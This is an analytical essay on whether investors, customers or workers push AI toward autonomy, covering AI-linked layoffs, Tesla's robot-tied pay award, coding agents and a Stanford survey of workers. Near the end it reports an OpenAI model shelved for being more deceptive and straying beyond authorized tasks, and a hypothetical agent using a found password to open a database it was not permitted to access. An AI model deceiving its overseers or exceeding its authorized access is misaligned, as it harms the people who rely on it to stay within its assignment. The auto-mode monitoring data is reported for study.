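Investors don't seem to reward AI layoffs as reliably as Block's share price alone would suggest. CNBC tracked 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, and 13 were trading below their announcement-day price as of May 15, 2026. Those 13 had fallen by an average of about 25 percent, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Nike was down about 35 percent, Salesforce 32 percent and the freelance marketplace Fiverr 54 percent.

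Briefs concludes that investors have turned against such layoffs. The count is too weak to support this. If each share had an even chance of falling, 13 or more of the 23 would fall about a third of the time. The count also doesn't subtract the market's return, as an event study would, and it covers a different length of time for each company. Salesforce sells software by the seat, so the February sell-off probably explains part of its decline. Fiverr may have suffered because clients can now get from AI some of the work they used to buy from freelancers, in which case investors were punishing the company for what AI did to its sales. (Fiverr is also not in the S&P 500, though Briefs describes all 23 companies as members.)

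The count is still evidence against the claim that blaming AI for layoffs produces a large and lasting gain. If it did, most of these companies should have been trading higher, and they weren't. Block's shares kept most of their February gain and then rose further, but Block also kept raising its forecasts.

### How investors' expectations become purchases

A quarter of S&P 500 companies (about 125) mentioned at least one measurable effect of AI in the first three months of 2026, up from 13 percent (about 65) a year earlier, according to a Morgan Stanley count cited in Quartz's *AI isn't replacing workers*. The effect need not be a saving on labor, since a company could also report faster service or higher sales.

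Bank of America says that AI "saves us about 2,000 people" who would otherwise write code. Yet the bank's headcount was flat in 2025, and its finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, expected it to drift down in 2026 through decisions not to hire. The 2,000 are mostly people the bank avoided employing or moved to other work. This is also labor substitution, but outsiders cannot check the number.

A company that has to give investors a number may prefer autonomous AI for that reason alone. In the insurance example, suppose the drafting aid saves each claims handler 40 minutes of an eight-hour day. Twelve handlers together save one person's workday, but each may use the time to write better letters or go home on time, so the insurer has nothing to announce unless it reorganizes the department. If an agent closes files by itself, the insurer can count those files, divide by a handler's usual output,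 and present the result as a number of jobs. The drafting aid could be just as valuable, but its benefit would be harder to present on an earnings call.

If that insurer buys the agent, some of the demand may have started with shareholders who heard a rival report its savings. Executives can feel this pressure without anyone applying it directly, because they watch one another's share prices. Dorsey told investors that most companies would make similar cuts within a year and that he didn't want to be "forced into it reactively". Block had its own reasons to care what investors thought. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), and it spent $2.3 billion buying back its own shares in 2025.

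Alchian described this kind of imitation, including the risk of copying the wrong feature. An executive who sees Block's shares rise 17 percent doesn't know whether investors liked the AI, the smaller payroll or the forecast of higher gross profit. The easiest feature to copy is the explanation. A company can buy some AI, cut staff it meant to cut anyway and credit the software. The vendor gets real revenue whether or not the software does much. If the vendor shows that revenue to investors as proof that employers want agents, the original forecast appears to have come true.

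Besides cutting jobs, Block recently launched Builderlab, a commercial version of AI tools it developed for its own staff, in which people and agents work together. Its chief operating officer, Owen Jennings, expects the fourth quarter of 2026 to be the first in which Block earns revenue directly from AI tools. Builderlab is easier to sell if other employers believe that AI let Block do without 4,000 people, so Dorsey has a commercial reason to keep saying that it did.

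## Tesla's pay award tied to robots and driverless cars

On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for the electric-car maker's chief executive, Elon Musk, that depends partly on how many robots and driverless taxis the company puts into use. Most companies keep such product targets private, but Tesla published and defined its targets in a contract. Its shareholders were voting on much more specific terms than the investors who bid up Block's shares, who could have been responding to any part of that company's news.

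The shareholders didn't write the contract, though. Tesla's board negotiated it with Musk, and the shareholders could only accept or reject the whole package.

### How the award works

Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports the vote on the award and reproduces the agreement. The award has 12 equal parts, which total 423.7 million shares, about 12 percent of the company. To earn each part, Musk has to raise Tesla's market value to the next target, from $2 trillion for the first part to $8.5 trillion for the last, and meet one more operating goal. Tesla's market value has to average the target over both six months and 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price isn't enough.

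Musk can meet the 12 operating goals in any order, within ten years of September 3, 2025:

- 20 million vehicles delivered, counting every Tesla since the first
- 10 million active subscriptions to FSD ("full self-driving"), Tesla's driving software
- one million robots delivered
- one million robotaxis in commercial operation
- adjusted EBITDA of $50, $80, $130, $210 and $300 billion over four consecutive quarters (five goals)
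- adjusted EBITDA of $400 billion in three separate four-quarter periods (three goals)

Adjusted EBITDA is profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other costs, including pay in shares.

If Tesla's market value reached $2 trillion, one part of the award would be worth about $20 billion. Tesla subtracts the shares' value when it granted them, which would leave Musk about $8 billion. At a market value of $8.5 trillion, the whole award would be worth about $1 trillion before Tesla subtracted $142 billion for the same reason. Tesla's preliminary estimate of the award's fair value was only $87.75 billion, presumably because Musk may never earn most of it.

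### What counts toward the goals

The robotaxi goal is the only one that clearly requires autonomy. Tesla must have a daily average of one million robotaxis in service over three months. Each has to carry passengers "without a human driver in the vehicle", so a taxi with a safety driver at the wheel doesn't count. The definition has no crash-rate requirement and doesn't rule out help from a remote operator.

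The robot goal is much looser. A "Bot" is any robot or other mobile product, except a vehicle, that Tesla makes and that uses artificial intelligence. It doesn't have to work unaided, replace a worker or look like Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. A robot that someone steers remotely could count if it also used AI. Read literally, the definition could also cover a robot vacuum cleaner, although the board has to interpret the terms in good faith and would presumably object. Tesla does have to hand each robot over to someone else, so a thousand robots working unaided in its own factory would normally not count.

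Supervised driving software also counts, because the agreement requires only "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) includes subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) in the award's total, but states that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The agreement sets no minimum price, so Tesla could also reach 10 million subscriptions by lowering the price.

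The vehicle goal and the eight profit goals don't mention autonomy. Musk could in principle earn nine of the 12 parts, up to a market value of $6 trillion, without selling any robots or driving subscriptions. He could earn the tenth part with subscriptions to supervised driving and the eleventh with remotely steered robots, so only the last part requires robotaxis.

The profit goals make this route unlikely. A profit of $400 billion would be nearly four times Tesla's total revenue of $104 billion in the year to June 2026. A million robots wouldn't come close to producing that much. If Tesla sold robots for $30,000 and made a $6,000 profit on each, it would have to sell 67 million a year. If it instead hired them out to employers and made a profit of $20,000 a year on each, it would need 20 million. Few employers would pay that much for a machine unless it did work they would otherwise pay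 a person to do, so the profit goals put more pressure on Tesla to replace labor than the goal of a million robots does.

Two other clauses make the product goals less binding. From September 2028, Musk can earn shares on market value alone if an event outside Tesla's control, including government "action or inaction", seriously hinders its robots, robotaxis or driving software. The government provision could matter soon. US regulators have sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified that the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, meets federal safety standards, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

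All the operating goals also disappear if control of Tesla changes hands. In October 2026, Tesla refused to answer questions about a possible merger with SpaceX, which Musk also runs, as 郭 (2026) reports in *特斯拉利润暴跌4成！马斯克也坐不住了，连放七大招*. A merger might trigger the clause, depending on its terms. In either case Musk would still have to meet the market-value targets, so the award depends more on Tesla's share price than on its robots and driverless cars.

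### Sales and deployments by late 2026

| Goal | Around September 2025 | Around September 2026 | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles delivered | 8.5 million | 10.2 million | 20 million |
| Active FSD subscriptions | 1.04 million | 1.74 million | 10 million |
| Robots delivered to others | None | None | 1 million |
| Robotaxis | A small fleet with safety staff | Perhaps 100 to 250 without a driver | 1 million |
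| Adjusted EBITDA over a year | $13 billion | $15.3 billion (to June) | $50 to $400 billion |

The 2025 profit figure comes from the pay consultancy Meridian (2025), and the latest delivery figures come from Lambert's *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (2026).

Tesla could meet the vehicle goal in 2032 by selling cars at its current rate of about 1.7 million a year. If it keeps adding 260,000 a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it will reach 10 million subscriptions in 2034, a year before the deadline. Tesla could meet these two of the four product goals with ordinary cars and software that a person supervises.

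Tesla hasn't disclosed how many robotaxis it runs without a driver, so the number in the table is a guess based on mileage. Its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and nearly 2 million by the end of September (李, 2026, *特斯拉 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 7.87 亿美元，同比下降 43%*). The increase works out to about 23,000 miles a day, which 115 cars could cover at 200 miles each, or 230 cars at 100 miles each. Few of them seem to be in Austin, where the service began, since only eight cars were active there over a week in September (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*). Even the higher guess is less than 0.03 percent of the goal.

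The robots are further behind. Tesla began production of Optimus at its factory in Fremont, California, in the third quarter, but it plans to use the first robots to collect training data, so they won't count toward the award. Musk now expects to deliver robots to outside customers in 2027 and to make 20,000 a week by the end of that year. At that rate, making a million would take 50 weeks. He has been too optimistic before. Tesla had originally planned to mass-produce Optimus in 2025, according to Longport's summary of the company's October 2025 earnings call.

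### Whether anyone was paying

When shareholders voted, Tesla had about a million paying FSD customers, who were buying assistance, since the driver still supervised the car. Demand has grown since then, and more than 75 percent of new Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter of 2026 came with an FSD subscription, up from more than 55 percent in the second quarter. This suggests that customers want a car that does more of the driving, though not necessarily one that drives unsupervised.

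Tesla's robotaxis had a few customers. R&D World describes a limited service in Austin from June 2025, with a waitlist for the app. Two weeks before the vote, Tesla said its taxis had driven 250,000 miles there and more than a million in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they had drivers. Tesla hoped to remove the safety staff from parts of Austin by the end of the year, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). That took longer than planned, and in August 2026 *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision.

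Optimus was still a prototype with no outside buyers, and Tesla had yet to solve problems with the robot's hands and supply chain. Existing demand therefore can't explain the goal of a million robots, although Musk and the board may have been right to expect demand later.

Musk said on the same call that Optimus could become the largest product in the world, Teslarati reports. Little of Tesla's share price depends on its current profit. At the closing price of $386.47 on October 21, 2026, the company was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, about 400 times its net income over the previous four quarters. At 20 times net income, it would be worth $64 billion. Nearly all of the remainder is a bet on growth. Tesla's accounts don't show how much of the share price depends on Musk's prediction, and investors may disagree about how much of the growth will come from robots, taxis, software, batteries or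 ordinary cars.

### Supporters and opponents

About 77 percent of the votes cast for or against the award supported it, including any votes Musk cast for his own pay. *Proxy Paper* (2025), a report by the shareholder voting adviser Glass Lewis, puts his stake at 15.32 percent. If he voted all of it in favor, about 71 percent of the other votes were also in favor. His stake may include shares he couldn't vote, which would make that figure slightly higher.

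Tesla's board mainly argued that the company might lose Musk. In a letter to shareholders, it wrote that companies were racing to bring AI to market and that it "could not risk losing the best leader in the industry". It also stressed that Musk would earn nothing unless he performed. Vote Tesla, a website that collected supportive commentary, quotes one writer who thought earning the award would be "fiendishly difficult".

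Glass Lewis recommended voting against the award because it was "excessively dilutive", meaning that the new shares would shrink existing shareholders' stakes too much. Laura Montoya, treasurer of New Mexico, whose public pension funds own Tesla shares, called the offer "unconscionable" in a statement quoted in a press interview that Tesla filed. In a letter published by SHARE (2025), investors accused the board of pursuing Musk so relentlessly that it had damaged the company's reputation and delayed its goals.

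Full self-driving is one of the delayed goals listed in the letter. These opponents objected to the size of the award and the board's deference to Musk, and at least some of them wanted autonomy sooner. The 23 percent who voted no therefore can't be counted as investors who preferred assistive products. Many who voted yes may simply have wanted to keep Musk, and would have approved goals based on trucks or batteries.

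The votes of the largest funds are also hard to interpret. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held about 570 million shares, slightly more than the total voted against the award. Other investors opposed it too, so the three almost certainly didn't all vote their full holdings against it. Much of their money is in index funds, which have to hold Tesla shares whatever the funds' managers think of robots.

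### Musk's influence

The award may show more about Musk's bargaining power than about investors' preferences. On the October 2025 call, he said he wanted enough influence to avoid being ousted after building a "robot army", according to Longport. Meridian reports that he had asked for 25 percent of the votes. Most chief executives couldn't make such a demand, and few boards would be so afraid of losing their chief executive.

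The goals also came from Musk. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said in an interview filed by Tesla that "they're the goals that Elon has" as well as the company's, and that the award brought Tesla's existing Master Plan IV to life. Tesla was developing Optimus and running taxis in Austin before it granted the award, so shareholders endorsed a plan that was already under way.

Tesla has since removed the production lines for two older cars, the Model S and Model X, from its Fremont factory and is installing lines for its Optimus robot in their place. Research spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 69 percent higher than a year earlier, and operating profit fell 56 percent. Shareholders had approved a contract that rewards this large change in what Tesla makes, but Musk might well have made the change without the award. The Model S and X were selling poorly, which gave Tesla another reason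 to stop making them.

Musk's influence is a good reason not to generalize from the contract, but a weaker reason to discount the evidence from the share price, because he can't make other investors pay 400 times net income for Tesla's shares. They have let Tesla spend heavily on robots that nobody outside the company has received, while its profits fall. But some of them are probably betting on Musk personally, who also runs SpaceX, which claimed a $28.5 trillion market before it listed. Another carmaker with the same plans might therefore not get the same price.

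## Coding agents: autonomy that users pay for

Programmers have been paying for AI since 2022, and many now pay far more for systems that need less supervision, whereas Tesla's shareholders are betting on robots that no customer has received. Coding is therefore the best evidence that customers, rather than investors, are pushing AI toward autonomy. A programmer who subscribes with her own money chooses the product she uses, instead of having an employer choose it for her.

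### From finishing lines to finishing tasks

Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, began selling Copilot to the public in June 2022 for $10 a month. Copilot suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. By January 2024 it had 1.3 million paying subscribers, which at that price would bring in about $156 million a year. In 2023 the startup Anysphere released Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, for $20 a month. Cursor also began as an aid to programmers, but in late 2024 Anysphere added an agent that could edit many files and run commands.

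Cognition started with an autonomous agent, Devin, which it announced in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Devin would take an assignment, plan the work, write the code and test it. A month later, investors reportedly valued Cognition at $2 billion, although hardly anyone could use Devin yet. Devin went on general sale that December for $500 a month.

Claude Code, the last of these agents, began as an experiment by an Anthropic engineer, and his colleagues started using it before the company sold it. Anthropic released a preview in February 2025 and the full product in May. Claude Code reads a project, edits its files and runs its tests, and at first users had to approve each action. Individuals could get it through subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month, and companies could pay by use.

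The table compares each developer's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) with its valuation by investors. Most figures come from the companies' own announcements.

| Product | Run-rate revenue | Developer's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | $1 million (September 2024) | $2 billion (April 2024) |
| Devin | $73 million (June 2025) | $10.2 billion (September 2025) |
| Cursor | $100 million (January 2025) | $2.6 billion |
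| Cursor | $500 million (June 2025) | $9.9 billion |
| Cursor | $1 billion (November 2025) | $29.3 billion |
| Claude Code | $500 million (August 2025) | $183 billion for all of Anthropic |
| Claude Code | $2.5 billion (February 2026) | $380 billion for all of Anthropic |

For Devin, funding clearly came before revenue. Investors valued Cognition at about 2,000 times the revenue Devin would have five months later, compared with 26 times revenue for Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in January 2025. At an earlier stage, in August 2024, investors valued Anysphere at about $400 million, a fifth of Cognition's valuation that April, even though Cursor already had paying customers. The promise of an autonomous engineer probably explains much of the difference, though Cognition's founders were also famous for winning programming competitions.

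The early product didn't justify that premium. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks that the research lab Answer.AI gave it around the end of 2024. In April 2025 Cognition cut the entry price from $500 a month to $20, though the cheaper plan included less use. A price drop like that threatens any forecast based on salaries. Devin's revenue grew quickly afterwards, so the investors may have been early rather than wrong. But by November 2025 they valued Anysphere at almost three times as much as Cognition, even though Cognition had by then bought another coding company, Windsurf. Investors had favored the more autonomous product when neither company had much revenue, then paid more for the one that sold better.

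Claude Code's revenue came from rapid adoption after its release. *How much more software do we really need?* (Noahpinion, 2026) attributes Anthropic's rise to coding agents, and *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) links the company's lead over OpenAI to Claude Code.

Investors still made Claude Code possible. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars before it sold the product, and some of that money paid to train the model it runs on. Investors may also have subsidized low prices that attracted customers. But Anthropic was making an operating profit by the second quarter of 2026, with revenue still growing fast, so subsidies don't explain the later demand well. Investors funded a general model that could have run either a drafting aid or an agent, and customers spent heavily on the agent.

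### Why agents might win without investors

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, predicted something like this before any of these products existed. His essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only tools, which give people information and leave the actions to them. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Branwen argues that people would abandon tools for agents because agents get more done and because acting makes an AI more intelligent.

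His economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the original time, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a programmer spends an hour on a task, including ten minutes checking and approving the work. If AI does the other 50 minutes of work ten times faster, the task takes 15 minutes, making it four times faster overall. Checking now takes two-thirds of the time. Even infinitely fast AI could only make the task six times faster unless she spent less time checking. The better the AI gets, the more she gains by checking less, even if her employer has no shareholders.

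Branwen's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can always act as a tool by giving advice and doing nothing else. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when not to act. He expects it to be better in practice, because an AI that acts can choose what to compute and what to learn from. His examples include models that focus on the most informative parts of an input, models that select the most useful training data, and AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game contained.

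Coding agents also gain information by acting. Claude Code can run a program, read the error message and try again, whereas a completion tool that suggests a faulty line doesn't receive the resulting error.

The early history of Devin shows a gap in the proof, which concerns the best possible agent rather than the one on sale. In 2024, most programmers were better off with Copilot. Branwen partly allows for this by conceding that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. He also lists reasons adoption might be slow or stop, including regulation and fear of rare disasters.

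A larger problem with using his argument to explain the loss of human approval is that an agent that searches files and runs tests gets the benefit of acting even if it must ask before publishing the result. The argument about intelligence supports giving AI freedom to investigate, but has little bearing on who should make the final decision. Only the economic argument favors removing the person who approves the work, and it holds only if her checks cost more than they are worth.

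Branwen thinks that users want results and accept advice only as a substitute, just as drivers would rather arrive than receive good directions. Some of the AI companies' harshest critics agree with him about demand. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and a page on its website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that companies build agents because doing so makes business sense and gives users what they want.

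### When longer delegation became useful

A programmer gains little by delegating a ten-minute task to an agent, because explaining it and checking the result can take as long as doing it. Longer tasks are worth delegating even if the agent often fails. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and its failed attempts are useless. Delegating a one-hour task saves nothing on average if explaining and checking take half an hour. Delegating a 27-hour task saves an average of 9.5 hours, even if explaining and checking take four hours.

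AI crossed this range between early 2025 and late 2026, according to the evaluation organization METR. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays people to do each task, records how long they take, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. METR then estimates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

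The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, shortly after Anthropic previewed Claude Code. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These longer horizons give programmers a reason to delegate more, independent of how investors value a company.

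Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump in the estimate from about five hours to about 12 between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. The newer model's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR then had few tasks long enough to test it.

Ordinary work is also messier than the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its human testers start with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)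 tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmarks imply. For models available in September 2026, he estimates that benchmark trends imply a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a broader index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough. But if the horizon were only 12 minutes, it would be hard to explain why programmers let agents run for long periods, unless they found failures easy to spot or checked in along the way.

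Code often comes with tests, so a programmer can easily check whether an agent succeeded, which a manager reading a strategy memo can't do. This makes coding unusually well suited to autonomous agents. Their success there is therefore only limited evidence about the claims agent in the insurance example, whose mistakes might not appear until a customer complains.

### How programmers supervise agents

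*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. These were roughly the longest one in a thousand, and the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was steady across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder suggests that users may have come to trust the product or given it more ambitious tasks.

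New users let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Instead of approving each step in advance, they intervened when something looked wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in the study, as reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), that the product started out asking about every action, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to match a preference they already had.

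People with more expertise also delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An instruction from someone who seemed to be a novice at the task led to about five actions, while one from an expert led to 12. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15 percent of sessions and people with at least intermediate skill succeeded in 28 to 33 percent. Surveys and habits can mislead when users don't understand the work, but in these sessions the users best able to judge the work delegated the most to the agent.

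They also kept control of the goals, making on average about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. Someone who worked this way was still directing the agent, even if she never approved a command. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it doesn't cover the most autonomous use of the product.

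In August 2026 Anthropic changed the product to match what many users were already doing. It announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", where the programmer no longer has to approve each action because a separate model reviews them and blocks dangerous ones. This is a documented case of the last of the five links from forecast to behavior, in which a developer removes a human approval step by default.

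Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with the requests switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude not to ask again about a type of command. However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed.

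Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent of the same ones. Testers became less attentive as sessions went on, catching about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, so the experiment probably understates how careful people are, but the difference is still too large to dismiss.

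These results suggest why programmers stop approving each command but still review plans. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and spends ten seconds, or 28 cents of her time, on each approval request. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and she catches 13.6 percent of them, her employer pays about $20,000 for each one she stops. If she spends two minutes reading each plan and rejects 39 percent, each rejection costs $8.55. That is worthwhile if a bad plan would have wasted more than about five minutes of her time, so even an employer with no interest in replacing her would make the same choice.

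Auto mode's design is also hard to explain by revenue alone. It became the default first on plans that charge mainly a monthly fee, where a longer run uses more of Anthropic's computing and earns it little directly. Companies with enterprise contracts had to opt in at first, so that their administrators had time to review the change. Anthropic also stopped charging users of the cheaper plans for the safety check. In the quarter of sessions that had no checks at all, switching to auto mode would reduce the agent's autonomy.

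Still, only a quarter of sessions started with permission requests switched off. Two months after confidentially filing to list its shares, Anthropic changed the default for users who had never chosen a setting. It told customers that teams using auto mode submitted about 25 percent more finished changes, although the teams that adopted it early may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic had previously argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". A company that believes this has a reason to increase autonomy faster than users would on their own. Users can restore the old setting with a keystroke, so a sustained return to manual approval would show that Anthropic had misjudged them.

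### Employers who reward AI use

A programmer at a large company may have less choice. Noahpinion describes employers who judged staff by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI developers charge for. Meta briefly kept a leaderboard of token use. One entrepreneur told employees to spend as much on tokens as they earned in salary, with no clear idea of what they were making. He based AI spending on payroll, much as the venture funds do, before he knew what the work was worth.

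Some of this spending produced little. The startup EntelligenceAI examined data on more than 2,000 companies and found that 18 percent of their token spending led to products that reached users. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he couldn't yet connect AI use with more useful features. Noahpinion describes much of the waste as normal experimentation with a new technology and says a temporary push may help with programmers who would otherwise stick to old habits.

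Because of this waste, some of Claude Code's revenue is poor evidence of what programmers want. Executives may have been responding to shareholders, competitors or their own excitement. But by June 2026 buyers were beginning to correct themselves, with Microsoft canceling Claude Code licenses and Salesforce rewriting employees' targets to measure output instead of AI use. Anthropic's revenue kept growing afterwards, which would be surprising if most of it had come from employees trying to meet a quota.

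### Limits that developers accepted

OpenAI's decision to shelve a highly autonomous model suggests that investors do not reward autonomy above everything else. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

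OpenAI gave up the model's potential revenue in a business where customers quickly move to the newest release. The loss was limited because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The decision also served customers, because a programmer who lets an agent work unattended has to trust it to stay within its assignment. A model that strays is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that developers don't treat all autonomy as valuable, but it doesn't show that they would hold back an obedient agent to protect jobs.

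Microsoft has proposed a stricter limit in a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, described in THE Journal's September 2026 article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. For example, a coding agent without permission to open a database would have to stop and report the problem, even if it had found a working password in another file. If the vendor were paid by result, it would lose its fee for that task.

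Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft also covers only Microsoft's own models, and Copilot lets programmers choose models from other developers. A programmer who found Microsoft's models too quick to give up could switch to a rival's without leaving Copilot.

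## What workers want compared with what startups build

Programmers can often choose their own AI tools, and many have chosen agents. Most office workers use whatever software their employer buys, so sales figures are weak evidence of what they would prefer. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University asked workers directly what they wanted, then matched AI startups to the tasks they were working on. About 41 percent of the matches involved work that people would rather keep.

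The figure gives less support than it seems to for the claim that investors favor automation workers didn't ask for, mainly because of how the study matched startups to tasks.

### How the study measured workers' wishes

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation. One example is a credit analyst studying financial statements to judge the risk of a loan. Shao and colleagues kept tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers through LinkedIn and two sites for paid online work, Prolific and Upwork. The final sample covers 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks. Another 52 people, all AI experts, rated what the AI agents of the time could do, with at least two rating each task.

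Each worker described her job in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks she had done herself. She also had to consider how much she enjoyed each task and how worried she would be about losing her job to AI.

Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the task completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. In 69 percent of the responses at or above 3, workers said automation would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3.

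Another question placed each task on what the study calls the Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Equal partnership with AI was workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, or 45.2 percent. This is the share of occupations, not of respondents, as Stanford (2025) reported. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They chose the same level for 26.9 percent and less for the remaining quarter.

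The study treats these answers as the level of involvement workers want, but workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A claims handler who would like to stop writing letters might still choose H4 because she expects the AI to get the facts wrong. Among workers who expressed worries about AI in the interviews, 45 percent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23 percent feared that it would replace them. Answers based on distrust should change as AI improves. The automation question is a better guide to lasting preferences, because workers are instructed to assume that the AI can do the whole task.

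### An accounting task in the four zones

Shao and colleagues combined automation desire with the experts' ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers want automation | AI could do it in early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red Light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6% |

Preparing and analyzing financial records, one of the accountants' tasks, is among the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to automate. Its average score was 1.75, which is what four accountants would produce if they answered 1, 2, 2 and 2. This low score puts the task in the Red Light Zone if the experts thought AI could do it, and in the Low Priority Zone if they didn't.

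The researchers then looked at startups from Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives very young companies money and advice in return for shares. The accelerator's website listed 5,156 companies in April 2025, and the researchers used a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, to classify 1,723 of them as AI companies. They also used the model to check, from each company's description, whether its intended users included accountants who do this task. Each company that met this test counted as one match in an unwanted zone. A company could match many tasks, so the 41.0 percent is a share of matches, not companies.

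People in related jobs can feel very differently about automation. Payroll clerks rated automating the recording of pay adjustments 4.60 out of 5 on average, and tax preparers rated automating the scheduling of client appointments 5. A startup that automates a company's finances could please the payroll clerks and upset the accountants, and the study would count both matches.

### Whether the mismatch comes from investors

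The two unwanted zones contain 44.2 percent of all the tasks, so a startup that picked tasks at random would choose unwanted work slightly more often than the real startups did. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of startups per task. These results suggest that founders pay little attention to what workers want, but not that investors steer them toward unwanted work.

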